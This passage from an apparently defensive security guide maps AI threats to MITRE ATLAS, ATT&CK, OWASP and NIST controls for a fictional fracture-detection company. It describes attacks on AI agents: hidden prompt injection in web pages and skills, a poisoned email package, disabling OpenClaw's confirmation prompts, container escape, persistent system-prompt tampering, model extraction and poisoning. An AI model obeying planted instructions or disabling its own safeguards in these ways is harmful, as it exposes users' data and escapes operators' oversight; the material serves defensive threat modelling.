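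Each case study has a separate label, Exercise or Incident. EchoLeak is an exercise, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone used it against real victims. The Postmark case is an incident. Somebody published a package that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, and kept it harmless until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. A new version then secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher. If the fracture company's assistant sent email through a package from a public registry, the Postmark case would be more relevant than EchoLeak.

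ATLAS also has an incident entry for the campaigns that Anthropic reported against its Claude models. Three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The rival copied the fracture model in much the same way, but on a far smaller scale.

Maturity describes a technique's history elsewhere, so a row marked Realized can still list the wrong technique. How much maturity helps in estimating likelihood is a separate question.

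### Why a technique can have several tactics

The same action can serve different purposes in different attacks, so ATLAS lists some techniques under more than one tactic.

AML.T0015, which covers evading a model, appears under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. It counts as Initial Access when an attacker gets in by fooling a face-recognition login. Two people in China did this to a local government tax system and went on to collect $77 million through fraudulent invoices. It counts as Defense Evasion when an attacker uses it to avoid detection. Skylight, a security company, demonstrated this by finding a string that, when added to a malicious file, got it past Cylance's AI malware detector. It counts as Impact when the model's wrong answer is itself the damage, as when someone alters an X-ray so that a fracture-detection model reports a break.

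The 2026.07 file lists prompt injection (AML.T0051) only under Execution, although attackers also use injected text to get into a system or to leave lasting instructions behind. ATLAS has separate techniques for some of these purposes. In its report on the OpenClaw agent, MITRE (2026) lists "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" under Initial Access and "LLM Prompt Injection" under Execution, and describes the vulnerability in identical words for both. "AI Agent Context Poisoning", under Persistence, covers planting text in an agent's memory or in a long conversation.

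One hidden sentence can therefore need several entries if it serves several purposes. For each step, the team should record only the tactics that apply. AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, but a row about the assistant running an ordinary search needs only Execution. If the search tool can read files that the attacker could not, Privilege Escalation applies as well. If the team copied all three tactics into every row, a chart of its threats by tactic would mostly reflect how MITRE files techniques.

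### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It can run commands, use stored credentials and install add-ons called skills. In February 2026, a MITRE investigation mapped four reported attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, providing a good public example of the matching procedure.

In the first attack, dated 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other applications. The researcher also used the agent's chat page to get it to use its skills and to gain root access (full administrative control) inside its container, the isolated environment where it ran. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS cases, divides this case into ten steps with ten different techniques. Two of the steps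 involve obtaining credentials.

In the next day's case, a researcher hid a prompt in a skill and published it on ClawdHub, where users share skills. When somebody ran the skill, the agent carried out a command that contacted the researcher's server. MITRE reported more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but also that the researcher had exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy. According to the later ATLAS file, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. This smaller figure is a better guide to how many people the attack reached.

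The 1 February case relied on an ordinary web flaw, now tracked as CVE-2026-25253. The victim clicked a link, and a script in the victim's browser stole a login token for OpenClaw's control page. The script used the token to turn off confirmation prompts in the agent's settings and to escape from the container. It could then run commands directly on the victim's computer.

In the last case, dated 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, and the agent ran a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

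MITRE drew the attacks as one graph to find the steps they share, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. According to MITRE, the common ones are direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. The case summaries show where each appears.

| Case | Prompt injection | What the agent or its computer ran | Agent's configuration |
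|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages (AML.CS0048) | Direct, through the chat page | Skills, leading to root access in the container | Read for credentials |
| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | Hidden in the skill | A command that contacted the researcher's server | No change described |
| One-click link (AML.CS0050) | None described | Commands on the victim's computer | Changed to switch off confirmation |
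| Remote control (AML.CS0051) | Hidden in a web page | A script | Instructions added to future system prompts |

Prompt injection appears in three of the four cases, so even a perfect filter for hidden instructions would not have stopped the fourth, the one-click attack. All four end with the agent or its computer running something for the attacker, so limiting what the agent can run would affect more of the attack paths than a prompt filter would. In the one-click case, however, the attacker had already escaped from the container, so the limits would also have to apply outside it.

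The table also shows how much judgement the matching takes. For example, adding instructions to future system prompts could count as poisoning the agent's context or as modifying its configuration. The red-teaming entry in the ATLAS file classifies unauthorised changes to system prompts as configuration changes (AML.T0081), which favours the second reading, but two careful people could still disagree.

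Four cases are also weak evidence that any technique is common. Researchers produced all four within ten days, so the counts partly reflect what they chose to try. The ATLAS file labels all four cases as exercises, though MITRE's report calls them incidents.

Not every technique in MITRE's table is new. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" and introduces the table in similar terms, but it had added two of the listed techniques, Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, to ATLAS the previous September. Most of the table applies to any agent with similar permissions, so it is worth reading for teams that use a different agent.

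The OpenClaw community has drafted its own threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, using ATLAS and data flow diagrams. It starts with the components in scope, including the agent runtime, the gateway that handles logins, the chat integrations and the skill marketplace.

### Matching by machine

Matching by hand is slow, and small companies may have nobody who knows the catalogues well. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield to help them. The user describes a system and its technology on a web page. The tool adds recent threat information from the US National Vulnerability Database and AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange, then prompts an OpenAI model to list threats under the six STRIDE headings (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). It uses further prompts to generate matching ATT&CK techniques, risk scores, mitigations, test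 cases and an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to an attacker's goal.

Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 threats that experts had written in 15 case studies. The generated threats scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula and were close in meaning to the experts' versions. The tool mapped 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques.

Success here appears to mean that a threat received a technique, since Grofsky's results divide threats into mapped and unmapped. This is a measure of coverage, with the same flaw as Huwyler's incident test: a tool could score 100% by assigning T1078 to everything. To find out whether the matches are right, somebody has to prepare an answer key and calculate two other figures:

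precision = correct techniques assigned / all techniques assigned

recall = correct techniques assigned / all techniques in the answer key

Suppose a test has 20 threats and each needs three techniques, so the answer key contains 60. A tool assigns one technique to each of 17 threats, and 12 of those are correct. Coverage is 17/20, or 85%, and would be the same if all 17 were wrong. Precision is 12/17, or about 71%. Recall is only 12/60, or 20%, because the tool assigned at most one technique per threat.

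Threats described in similar words can match different techniques. "A rival copies the fracture model using a customer's account" probably means extraction through queries (AML.T0024.002), while "a rival copies the fracture model using an employee's account" probably means a stolen password and a file download (T1078 and T1530). A measure of semantic similarity would score the two sentences as nearly identical.

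A blank can also be the correct answer. An employee who accidentally posts the model file in a public folder is a threat to the company, but there is no attacker whose behaviour ATT&CK could classify. ATT&CK also has few entries for attacks on models, so a tool that uses only ATT&CK must leave many AI threats blank or force them into the nearest conventional entry. Pressure to raise coverage makes forced matches more likely.

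The same problem arises with detection rules. In a case study of 144 rules that search Windows logs for signs of attack, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that ATT&CK labels alone do not show the depth or quality of detection.

A tool like AegisShield is still useful for a first draft, especially if it suggests threats that the team had not considered. The team should ask it for one technique per step, with the sentence from the catalogue that supports each match, and then check every row. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE is planning its own AI agent, which will use the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, a searchable map of the catalogue. Access to the current catalogue should prevent invented or outdated identifiers, but the agent could still match a step to the wrong technique.

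### Keeping the identifiers current

A correct match can become wrong even if the system does not change, because MITRE keeps revising both catalogues. For example, ATT&CK v19, released on 28 April 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth, where an attacker hides while the security tools keep running, kept the old identifier, TA0005. Defense Impairment, where the attacker disables or damages those tools, received a new one, TA0112. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that some techniques belong to both tactics.

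MITRE also withdrew T1562, Impair Defenses. It merged the technique and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into the new T1685, Disable or Modify Tools, and renumbered the remaining sub-techniques. Most of the other techniques from the old tactic moved to Stealth or Defense Impairment, but Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* notes that a few went to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

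Suppose the fracture company wrote a row in 2025 for an attacker who switches off a server's security software, and labelled it with tactic TA0005 and technique T1562.001. If a script checks the row against the current catalogue, the technique fails because T1562.001 is no longer an active entry, so somebody will notice and fix it. The tactic passes without an error, but TA0005 now means Stealth, so the row describes an attacker who leaves the software running, which is the opposite of what the team meant.

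The same change affects ATLAS. Its 2026.07 file still has a Defense Evasion tactic, which links to TA0005 and includes AML.T0081, the technique for modifying an agent's configuration. The one-click OpenClaw attack turns off an agent's confirmation prompts. This disables a safeguard and so fits Defense Impairment, but a program that follows the link will label it Stealth.

MITRE released ATT&CK v19.2 in August and v20 on 13 October, followed by a small correction, v20.1. Its notes for v20 list new and revised techniques for company networks but no withdrawn ones, so a table already on v19 should take much less work to update than one still on v18.

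ATLAS is now released monthly, and its editions are labelled with dates such as 2026.07 instead of numbers such as 5.0.0. The edition label is the one to record, because other details in the file are easy to misread. The 2026.07 file begins with "format-version: 6.0.0", which looks like an old edition number but describes the layout of the data. The header gives 27 May 2026 as the date of last change, yet some entries date from 31 July.

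Each row should give the catalogue, its version, the identifier, the name and the date of the last check. The name helps readers spot wrong identifiers, including MITRE's own mistakes. In the ATLAS file, for example, the entry on guardrails refers readers to "AI Telemetry Logging" but links to AML.M0021, which is Generative AI Guidelines, instead of AML.M0024.

When an identifier changes, the team should keep the old one in the row alongside the new one. The updated row might read: "ATT&CK v20.1, T1685, Disable or Modify Tools, Defense Impairment (TA0112); previously T1562.001 in v18.1; checked 1 December 2026." The team can then still find the right row from old test reports and detection rules that use T1562.001. MITRE keeps earlier versions of the ATT&CK website online, so the team can also look up the old entry.

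Updating the mapping for a major ATT&CK release starts with MITRE's list of changes, which is available in human-readable and machine-readable forms. For v19, MITRE also published a crosswalk from old identifiers to new ones, which a script can use to replace withdrawn identifiers that have a single successor. A person then has to reread the rows whose techniques changed in meaning or moved to another tactic, and check whether any new techniques fit the rows left blank. Version 19, for example, added T1682 (Query Public AI Services), which covers attackers using these services to research and plan an attack. Minor releases usually need only a quick look because, according to MITRE's *Version History*, they mostly correct typing errors and data.

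A small company can use a script to compare the new ATLAS file with the old one and list only the changed entries that the table uses, since rereading the whole table every month would be excessive. The team can deal with those entries immediately and leave the full review until the system changes or the next major ATT&CK release comes out.

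## Naming weaknesses with the OWASP lists

Once the team has matched each step of an attack to a technique, its table shows what the attacker does but not what is wrong with the system. The OWASP lists name the flaws. A developer who gets a ticket labelled AML.T0086 will probably have to look it up, but many developers already know what "Excessive Agency" means.

Going through a list also turns up problems that don't involve an attack. Suppose the fracture company's assistant drafts a report that describes a break in the wrong wrist. ATT&CK and ATLAS have no technique for this because nobody attacked the system, so a table built only from attack steps would omit it. OWASP's list for language-model applications has an entry called Misinformation, so a team that works through the list will have to consider the possibility.

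### Which list to use

OWASP has separate lists for large language model (LLM) applications, AI agents and conventional machine learning. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is the most up to date, with a third edition dated 3 August 2026 on its resource page (OWASP, 2026). That page is the safest place to look for the new edition, because OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese technology site (Eric, 2026).

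OWASP published the first edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, labelled 2026, on 9 December 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the list ranks risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning. The leads of the LLM list say that a risk moves to the agentic list once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger further events.

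OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers conventional models, such as the one that finds fractures. It includes Input Manipulation Attack (ML01) and Model Inversion Attack (ML03), in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. RAND, a research organisation, uses these entries alongside older LLM ones in a table of security controls. A team can use the list's names, but the list is a draft (version 0.3) from 2023. OWASP's AI Exchange, which covers both conventional and generative models, is a better source for current threats.

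*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the software security company Mend.io, suggests asking whether each component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The fracture company's assistant can search a store of letters and send email, so the team needs the agentic list as well as the LLM list. The image model does neither, so it belongs under the machine-learning list.

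### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's generative AI project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records. The records had enough detail for the classifiers to sort 6,639 incidents, or 86%.

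The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of practitioners.

The table lists the ten entries with invented examples from the assistant. The third column gives each entry's part in an attack, based on an OWASP diagram as DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) and Eric describe it. An amplifier makes an attack worse after it has begun.

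| 2026 entry | 2025 rank | Part in an attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 1 | Entry point | Hidden text in a letter changes what the assistant does. |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Impact | A report contains another patient's details. |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 6 | Amplifier | The email function can send to any address. |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | 3 | Entry point | A downloaded email package copies every message to its publisher. |
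| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Entry point | Someone plants false advice in the guidelines that the assistant searches. |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Impact | One account submits thousands of long letters and runs up the bill. |
| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | Impact | A report names the wrong wrist. |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Amplifier | The assistant reveals its instructions and the names of its tools. |
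| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Amplifier | The search ignores which clinic is asking. |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | Amplifier | A clinic's browser runs code that the model put in a report. |

LLM08 was called System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and now covers any hidden content that the application gives the model, including tool descriptions. The embeddings in LLM09 are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, which software uses to find similar texts.

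A weakness can play more than one part in an attack. Eric points out that a compromised tool can make Excessive Agency the entry point. The numbering has also changed. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption, so a team with an older table has to update the numbers in its rows.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

The vote and the incident data agreed closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure. They also agreed on Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls Excessive Agency the clearest case of agreement. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, from tenth to sixth, mainly because practitioners had become more worried about cost.

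Misinformation had the widest gap between rankings, near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Because of the weighting, it rose only from ninth to seventh.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

A simple weighted average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. If it ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data, the best possible place outside the top ten, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked second in both, its average would be 2.0, and it would have ranked first overall. The final order must therefore reflect more than the two ranks, perhaps the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote or a limit on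 how far the data could move an entry.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection were less dangerous than practitioners believe.

DCOD credits the shortfall to filters that companies put in front of their models. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' methods are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from the security training site HackerDNA, reports that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, according to OWASP's own guidance. If so, filters are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Limits on what a fooled model can do may explain more of it.

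Some of the shortfall may come from how people record incidents. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products, so an attack on one company's private assistant might never appear in them. An attack that begins with hidden text and ends with leaked letters could also be recorded as a disclosure rather than an injection. Counts of attempted injections, including blocked ones, would help show whether attackers are failing or mostly doing something else.

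The better argument for ranking prompt injection first is how much damage it could do. Hostile text may reach a model through any outside material it reads, and text that gets into the model's memory or a retrieval store can affect every later session that uses that memory or store. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that each defence makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. The harm also grows with what the model can do. An attack might make a chatbot give an embarrassing answer, but could let someone obtain patients' letters through the fracture company's assistant.

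One objection to the vote is that it measures attention. Advait Patel, a security engineer who also spoke to ReversingLabs, said that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Misinformation is the best evidence for this objection. Mend.io's article argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, whereas many of the costly failures on record involved no attacker. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing company Invicti, calls even seventh place for Misinformation "probably still conservative".

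The incident data is also biased, because a database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers that became public but may miss a data theft that drew no attention. Neither the vote nor the data shows how often a problem will occur in a particular system, so the fracture company should give more weight to its own logs and tests.

### From an OWASP entry to other catalogues

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. The 2026 edition puts them all in one appendix, which Invicti says maps the ten entries to specific versions of nine frameworks. These include ATLAS, ATT&CK, the OWASP agentic list and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The two NIST frameworks are the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI.

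SP 800-53 is not one of the nine, so the appendix does not include its control identifiers. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is a better source. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's.

Two entries show what a team can get by following the links. The matches below are based on the catalogues' own descriptions, and the team should check them against the appendix and record which version of the appendix it used.

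| | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0029, Denial of AI Service; AML.T0034, Cost Harvesting; AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model |
| Software weakness | CWE-1427, failure to neutralise input used in a prompt | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption |
| NIST guidance | AI 600-1, information security | AI 600-1, information security |

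For prompt injection, the team can use the ATLAS link to check work it has already done, since its table lists AML.T0051.001 for the hidden text. The CWE number is useful to developers because many bug trackers and code scanners already use CWE. The NIST link is mainly for whoever writes the company's AI policy. It is much broader, as both entries lead to the same heading, which covers attacks on a system's availability as well as on its data.

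### One entry, several techniques, and the reverse

Unbounded Consumption matches three techniques because it covers three attacks. A vandal might flood the assistant with requests until clinics cannot use it. Someone else might send a few very expensive requests to run up the company's bill. A rival might collect the assistant's answers to train a copy. The third attack is easy to overlook under this title. According to Respan, which sells tools for testing AI agents, Model Theft had its own entry in the 2023 list before OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption.

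Prompt injection can also map to more than one technique. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a personal guide, pairs it with both AML.T0043 (Craft Adversarial Data) and AML.T0051 because an attacker can carry it out in different ways.

Conversely, one technique could match two OWASP entries, as when the assistant searches earlier letters for the attacker (AML.T0085.000). If the search software never checks which clinic a letter belongs to, the weakness is LLM09, and the fix is to change the search index. If the software can check but the assistant logs in with an account that can read everything, the weakness is LLM03, because excessive permissions are one of OWASP's three causes of excessive agency. The fix is an account with narrower permissions, though that may not be enough. An SC Media article produced with OWASP warns that attackers may be able to infer things about other customers'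 documents even when authentication controls are in place.

The team needs a rule for recording such cases, or the same threat will appear under several headings. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, written for the 2025 edition, gives each risk exactly one OWASP code and keeps any others as references. A sensible main code is the one for the flaw the company would fix to stop that step. The four steps of the attack on the assistant would then look like this.

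| Step | Technique | Main OWASP entry | Also related | Flaw in this system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker logs in to a clinic's email | T1078.004 | None | None | The clinic's email needs only a password. |
| Assistant follows hidden text | AML.T0051.001 | LLM01:2026 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | The model cannot reliably tell a letter from an instruction. |
| Assistant searches earlier letters | AML.T0085.000 | LLM03:2026 | LLM09:2026 | The search account can read every clinic's letters. |
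| Assistant emails letters out | AML.T0086 | LLM03:2026 | LLM02:2026; ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The email function accepts any address. |

Codes beginning with "ASI" come from the agentic list. Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) is only a related entry in the last row because it describes the result. A developer who saw only "LLM02" on a ticket would learn that letters might leak but not that the email function needs a list of permitted addresses.

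Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security faults, and that restricting its powers could make it less secure. He may be right about some maintenance agents, but an assistant that drafts fracture reports does not need the ability to send email to strangers.

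### Rank is not severity

The ranks from LLM01 to LLM10 compare whole categories of weakness across the field, using votes and incident counts. People often read them as an order of severity for their own system, but severity depends on what a particular flaw exposes.

HackerDNA gives a good counterexample from the ninth-ranked entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. OWASP cites two flaws there, in the retrieval products Milvus and RAGFlow. Both score 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale for software flaws.

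Severity also varies widely within a single entry. Invicti reports that OWASP's severity levels for Hidden Context Exposure run from informational to critical. The assistant does little harm by revealing that it must write reports in short paragraphs, but the exposure is an emergency if its hidden instructions contain the password for the email account.

A change in rank can mislead in the same way. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened it to cover more cases. Patel attributes the fall to the other entries becoming more urgent, while HackerDNA says developers already know how to fix this one. If either is right, a browser that runs code from a report is still no safer than it was in 2025.

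If the fracture company fixed its weaknesses in rank order, it would fix the search across clinics almost last, even though that flaw can expose a patient's details without any attacker. Eric's reading of the OWASP diagram suggests a better order: decide which impact would harm the company most, then find the weaknesses that lead to it. For this company that impact is probably the disclosure of patients' records, so the search and the email function should come before the risk of a large bill. OWASP keeps scoring separate from the list, in its Risk Rating Methodology and in AIVSS, its scoring system for agents.

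### Ten entries are not an inventory

A system can have none of the ten listed weaknesses and still be vulnerable, and overlooking this is the other common mistake. The LLM list covers only about a fifth of the 51 vulnerabilities in OWASP's own crosswalk. It also covers conventional attacks poorly. For example, someone who buys an employee's password and copies a model file exploits an ordinary login weakness that fits none of the ten entries well.

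A heading can also cover cases the team hasn't tested. Respan notes that the 2026 edition put several newer attacks under existing entries because OWASP thought thin new categories would split up the list for no benefit. Prompt Injection, for example, now includes instructions hidden in images and audio. If the fracture company tests only typed letters, it could mark the entry as done without having tested scanned ones. Each row should name the variant the team tested.

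Respan suggests finding the feature that makes each entry possible. If there isn't one, either the entry does not apply or the inventory is missing something. Data and Model Poisoning can apply to the fracture company even though it does not train the assistant's language model, because the entry also covers documents that a system retrieves. The assistant retrieves clinical guidelines and old letters, so the team needs to find out who can add or change them.

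Testing for some entries also requires more access than a tester usually gets. Talking to the assistant may reveal prompt injection, but it will not show where an email package came from or who changed a guideline last month. Respan advises labelling such entries "untested" instead of counting them as passes. The team can then ask the developers for the package records and the store's edit history.

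## Choosing security controls for each threat

Each row of the fracture company's table lists an attack technique and a flaw. Sometimes the flaw makes the fix obvious. For example, if the assistant's email function accepts any address, the developer should restrict it to the addresses of known doctors. The team should still look the threat up in SP 800-53, because the obvious fix usually depends on other safeguards. In this case, somebody has to limit who can add an address to the list (AC-6, least privilege), log what the assistant sends (AU-2, event logging) and make sure the next software update doesn't remove the restriction (CM-3, configuration change control).

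SAFE-AI suggests controls for the AI-specific steps of an attack, and MITRE's crosswalk from ATT&CK does the same for the conventional steps. NIST is writing its own guidance for AI systems but has published only an early outline.

### Where selection fits in NIST's process

US federal agencies generally choose controls by following NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for securing an information system. It is separate from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, despite the similar name. The steps are:

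1. Prepare: assign roles and decide how much risk the organisation will accept.
2. Categorize: rate the system by how much harm a failure would do.
3. Select: choose controls and adapt them to the system.
4. Implement: put the controls in place.
5. Assess: check whether they work.
6. Authorize: have a senior official accept the remaining risk and approve the system for use.
7. Monitor: keep checking the system and its controls.

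Kressel and colleagues change only the Prepare, Select and Assess steps. Prepare has 18 tasks, and SAFE-AI adds to four of them. In these four, the organisation brings in AI specialists, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, includes AI threats in its organisation-wide risk assessment, and checks that its shared controls suit AI systems. The last task is easy to skip, but a company-wide malware scanner that works well on office documents may be unable to read a model file.

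During the Select step, the team chooses controls, tailors them, assigns them to threats and parts of the system, and records the result in the system security plan. During the Assess step, the assessors plan their work, interview the people responsible, report what they find, and set deadlines for repairs. SAFE-AI gives the assessors extra questions but leaves the reports unchanged.

Leaving out Monitor is harder to defend. Kressel and colleagues themselves write that the risk of sensitive disclosures remaining after other controls requires some continuous monitoring. An AI system can also change substantially between assessments. If the fracture company retrains its image model every quarter, an assessment from March does not cover the model that clinics use in July.

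### From a threat to a list of controls

The core of SAFE-AI is a table of 40 threats. Each row describes the concern, then lists controls separately for the environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data. It also states the residual risk and gives a related ATLAS or ATT&CK technique. A second table has interview questions for each control, again divided by part of the system.

For the letter with hidden text, the team would start at the row for indirect prompt injection. It lists six controls, all for the platform:

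- AC-6, least privilege
- AU-6, review of audit records
- CM-5, access restrictions for change
- SI-3, malicious code protection
- SI-4, system monitoring
- SI-10, information input validation

Next, an assessor asks under AC-6 what prevents the chat plugin from reading sensitive information and what limits the language model's autonomy, and under SI-10 how the team updates and reviews its prompt filters. According to the residual risk entry, some hostile prompts may not look malicious.

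The next two steps, in which the assistant searches the earlier letters and emails them out, are harder to look up. Their identifiers are AML.T0085.000 and AML.T0086, but SAFE-AI dates from April 2025 and its copy of the ATLAS matrix stops at AML.T0063, so the team has to search by description. The row for excessive agency fits best. It lists AC-5 (separation of duties), AC-6 and CM-7 (least functionality), but omits AC-4 (information flow enforcement), which governs where data may go and is the natural control for a list of permitted addresses. SAFE-AI lists AC-4 under sensitive information disclosure, so the team should combine the two rows.

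Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect and recommend including them in the security plan. SAFE-AI labels 78 of them as part of NIST's moderate baseline, so an organisation that already uses that baseline will be familiar with these but needs to reread them with AI in mind. The other 22, which may be new to it, include penetration testing (CA-8), provenance (SR-4) and tainting (SI-20). Tainting means planting a hidden mark in a model or dataset so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

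None of the 100 controls comes from the Incident Response family, and the crosswalk excludes that family too. A team that relies on these two sources has no plan for a leak of the letters unless it adds one, starting with IR-4 (incident handling).

The questions also need checking before use. AC-7 covers unsuccessful login attempts, but SAFE-AI's questions for it are about simultaneous sessions, idle users and deepfakes, and none covers repeated wrong passwords. The evasion row mentions an "IRS gatekeeper" and another row names Google's DocumentAI, so parts of the table probably began as an analysis of one tax agency's form-processing system. A hospital supplier will probably need to rewrite those parts.

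### Loss of models and model poisoning

Two neighbouring rows show how much the lists vary in quality.

| Part of the system | Loss of models | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | AC-3, AC-6, CM-7, SC-37 | None |
| AI platform | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, CM-5 | None |
| AI model | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-24, SI-20 | SR-3 |
| AI data | AC-6 | None |
| Stated residual risk | Insiders; corruption that nobody notices | Insiders; attacks that monitoring and testing miss |

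"Loss of models" means an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. This requires write access to the model file, so Kressel and colleagues treat access control, and limits on write access in particular, as the main defence. Nine of the row's 19 entries come from the Access Control family. Besides AC-6, they include AC-3, which enforces permissions, and AC-5, which divides sensitive work between people. CM-5 restricts who can make changes, while AU-2 and AU-3 record who did what.

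The listed controls are reasonable for preventing the loss but poor for recovering from it. They don't include backup (CP-9), which SAFE-AI puts in a separate row about backup limitations, although a good copy of the file is the best remedy for a deleted model. SI-20 also seems misplaced in this row, because it helps an owner recognise a stolen model but doesn't help when a model has been destroyed.

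In SAFE-AI, model poisoning includes changes to a model's code, objective, parameters and training data. Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording baselines for the data and the model's performance. But the row for model poisoning lists only SR-3 (supply chain controls and processes), even though its residual risk entry discusses the limits of access control, monitoring and testing.

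If the fracture company followed the row exactly, the assessor would check SR-3 by asking how the company tracks the model's chain of custody. The company would have a good answer because it trained the image model itself. But an employee could relabel a few hundred images of fractured wrists as healthy without breaking the chain of custody, and the plan would still list poisoning as covered.

SP 800-53 has other controls that would help, and SAFE-AI lists several of them elsewhere. Its data poisoning row includes SI-4 and SI-10, and its AI bias row includes CA-2 (control assessments) and CM-2 (baseline configuration). The interview questions for SI-4 cover how the organisation detects poisoned data in a model. The suggested answer is to build a test set with human-verified answers, then investigate any results that differ. The short list is probably a drafting omission, not a judgement that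 testing is useless against poisoning.

The team can repair the row by turning each recommended measure into a control.

| Recommended measure | Control | Where SAFE-AI lists it | What the fracture company might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control access to models and data | AC-3, AC-6 | Loss of models | Let only two named people change training labels. |
| Test continually | CA-2, SI-4 | AI bias; data poisoning | Run each new version on 500 X-rays that radiologists have checked. |
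| Record baselines | CM-2 | AI bias | Record how often the model reports a fracture in a normal month. |

The last match is loose because CM-2 covers how a system is set up, not the statistics of its answers. Tests on ordinary X-rays would not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a special mark.

"Loss of data" has the same fault. Kressel and colleagues name access control and backup as key considerations, but the row lists neither. A team should read each threat's description as well as its identifiers, and label any control it adds as its own choice so that an auditor does not look for it in SAFE-AI. The length of a list is also a poor guide to how serious the threat is. Model poisoning has one entry and loss of models has 19, but that does not make model poisoning a smaller problem.

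The rows for model poisoning, data poisoning and AI bias all cite the same ATLAS technique, AML.T0020. Searching SAFE-AI by technique as well as by threat name is a quick way to find controls that one row has left out.

### Controls for the conventional steps

For steps with an ATT&CK identifier, the team can use the crosswalk from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center's analysts start from an ATT&CK mitigation, which describes a general kind of defence, and link it to both attack techniques and controls.

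For example, mitigation M1043 protects stored credentials. The analysts read ATT&CK's description of each technique M1043 is meant to stop, such as T1003, in which an intruder copies passwords out of the operating system. They then look for SP 800-53 controls that would do what the mitigation describes, review the candidates and record the links. In its example, the center links T1003 to six controls: AC-3, AC-4, CM-2, CM-6 (configuration settings), RA-5 (vulnerability scanning) and SI-4.

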